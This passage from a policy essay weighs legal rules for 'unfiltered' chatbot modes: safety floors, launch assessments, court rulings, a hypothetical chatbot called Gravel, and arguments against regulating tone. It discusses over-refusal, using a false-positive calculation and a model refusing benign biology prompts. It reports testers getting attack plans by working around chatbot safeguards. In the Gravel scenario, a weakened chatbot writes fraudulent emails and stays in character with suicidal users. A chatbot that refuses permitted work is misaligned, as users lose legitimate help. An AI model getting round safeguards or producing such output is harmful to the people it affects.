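A safety floor is the only candidate rule that directly prevents harm to both users and other people. It applies regardless of what the seller says or omits about the product. A company can meet it without giving up the product's persona, since a classifier outside the model can block much of the harmful content.

The hard part is deciding what goes on the list. Barthold regards a company's choice of guardrails as editorial judgment, like a newspaper's, which would make even a short list constitutionally suspect. A floor is most likely to survive a challenge where the output is already unlawful. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology shows that a sympathetic aim doesn't protect a law from challenge. xAI sued over the ban in July 2026, and Techdirt, which supports neither Musk nor such apps, called the law "ridiculously overbroad." A judge ruled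 against xAI in September, but Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) explains that the company lost because it had waited almost three months to sue, so the constitutional question remains open.

Some courts have distinguished a product's design from speech. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block a state law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalized feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). That reasoning would be hard to apply to a persona, since the developer writes the character. It might apply better to a filter that checks every answer for the same few things.

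A floor also needs a realistic standard. Government testers got attack plans from four leading chatbots by working around their safeguards, so a law that punished every failure would ban all four. It would be fairer to expect a company to block plain requests almost every time and quickly fix known ways around its safeguards. The company would have to test its safeguards in each mode, because training a model to play a crude character can change more of its behavior than its vocabulary.

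### Assessing a looser mode before launch

A launch assessment can cover harms that nobody listed in advance, such as a companion that makes lonely users feel guilty for leaving. It works only if the company must also fix the problems it finds. X's reports under the Digital Services Act show how a company can formally comply and still miss the main risk. The reports left out Grok, and Vergnolle found that they treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and access. A better rule would specify which products the assessment must include and let outsiders check it.

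Anthropic has volunteered for something like this. Neely describes an arrangement in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, works inside the company and publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto the assessments, though it can require redactions in categories it set in advance.

The rule would also need to define which changes require an assessment. According to xAI, a few restored lines of instructions caused Grok's antisemitic posts, so a duty that applied only to new modes would not have covered that change. A company could rerun automated tests before every change and write a full assessment only for a new mode, since a written report for every edit would be excessive.

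American law makes such assessments harder to require. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law requiring online services to report the risks their products posed to children, because the law made businesses "opine on and mitigate" children's exposure to harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice applies here too, and requiring a report of measured failure rates would be safer than requiring an essay about harm. A company that writes down a risk and launches anyway also creates evidence for a future plaintiff. That is reasonable if the company ignored the risk, but it gives lawyers a reason to keep the assessment vague.

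### One chatbot under all seven rules

A hypothetical text-only chatbot called Gravel has an optional adult mode that its maker advertises as "Unfiltered. Says what the others won't." In this mode, Gravel swears, mocks its users and tells dirty jokes. It still refuses to help with weapons, fraud or hacking, and it drops this persona when a user seems suicidal. The maker tested the mode before launch and checks the age of everyone who turns it on.

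A year later, the maker removes the outside classifier and retrains the model to refuse less. Gravel now writes fraudulent emails on request and stays in character with suicidal users. The advertising and the age check haven't changed. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the maker then stopped advertising the mode.

| Rule | Safeguards intact | Safeguards weakened, same advertising | Safeguards weakened, no advertising |
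|---|---|---|---|
| Boast ban | Probably breaks it | Breaks it | Complies |
| Evidence rule | Complies with good results | Complies if it publishes the bad results | Has no duty |
| Purpose rule | No unlawful purpose | No unlawful purpose | No unlawful purpose |
| Age limit | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Safety floor | Complies | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Inducement liability | Not liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |
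| Launch assessment | Complies | Breaks it unless the maker fixes the risks | Breaks it unless the maker fixes the risks |

Only the safety floor and the launch assessment clearly make a lawful product unlawful when its safeguards are weakened. The evidence rule would at least make the change public, if the maker had to test again. Inducement liability barely changes, because the claim "says what the others won't" doesn't promote a crime. The boast ban treats the two versions of Gravel backwards, prohibiting the safe one and permitting the dangerous one once the advertising stops.

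Ordinary deception law also produces the odd result that a regulator who checked only the advertisement's accuracy would have a better case against the safe version of Gravel. "Unfiltered" is literally false while Gravel's safeguards are intact, and it becomes truer as the maker removes them. The maker could solve this by advertising "Unfiltered language, same safety limits". *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) cites the FTC's warning that routine disclaimers may not cure a misleading message, so those words would have to be in the advertisement itself.

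None of the seven rules stops Gravel from being unpleasant to adults who chose it. But mockery can be dangerous for someone in distress, even if the chatbot never gives harmful instructions. The maker's promise to drop the persona for suicidal users is therefore as much a safeguard as the weapons filter, and a minimum standard that listed only forbidden information would omit it.

### The case against regulating looser restraint

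Every safeguard blocks some harmless requests. Suppose a chatbot receives 2,000 harmful requests in every million. If its filter catches all of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it stops 9,980 legitimate requests, about five for each harmful one. That may be acceptable for preventing attacks with biological weapons, but not for preventing rude jokes. The share of harmless requests blocked can also be far higher than 1%, as Claude Opus 4.7's refusals of benign biology prompts in *RefusalBench* showed. Scientists lose time to such refusals, and sellers of looser products gain customers. This is a good reason to include few safeguards in a safety floor and to measure their mistakes.

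Adults also have a strong claim to choose what they read. Barthold relies on a series of Supreme Court decisions about the right to receive information, including *Smith v. California* (1959), which overturned a bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that a seller liable for every book on the shelves will stock fewer, leaving the public with less to read. A chatbot company liable for every answer would similarly limit its answers. The argument is persuasive for crude humor, erotica and offensive opinions. It is much weaker when the output hurts someone else, because the right to read doesn't include a right to have a chatbot turn a neighbor's photograph into a nude image.

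Rules on tone are also easy to misuse for political ends. The FTC's draft grew out of a presidential order that builds on an earlier one listing "critical race theory" and "systemic racism" among objectionable ideas. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a later commission could use the same power over what chatbots say about vaccines or the climate. Disclosing a viewpoint might not protect a company. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that the FTC could charge Truthly, a chatbot that discloses its Catholic outlook but also promises the truth, with deception for giving religious answers. In 2004 the agency declined to judge whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced", because that would have meant evaluating the news itself. A rule against "irresponsible" or "edgy" personas would require the same kind of judgment, and officials would be tempted to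 find irresponsibility mainly in their opponents' chatbots. A rule against nonconsensual nude images of real people leaves far less room for that bias.

Finally, rules for sellers can't control models that people run themselves. Once someone has downloaded Hermes 4, no company can switch a safeguard back on, check the user's age or see what the user asks for. A developer could assess the risks before release, but only once, and other people may remove the safeguards later. Strict rules could push some dangerous users away from services that keep records and onto private computers with no such records.

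How much this weakens the rules depends on how determined the users are. A skilled criminal can set up a downloaded model in an evening. But many of the people who made undressed images of strangers on X would probably not have bothered if they had needed to install a model first.
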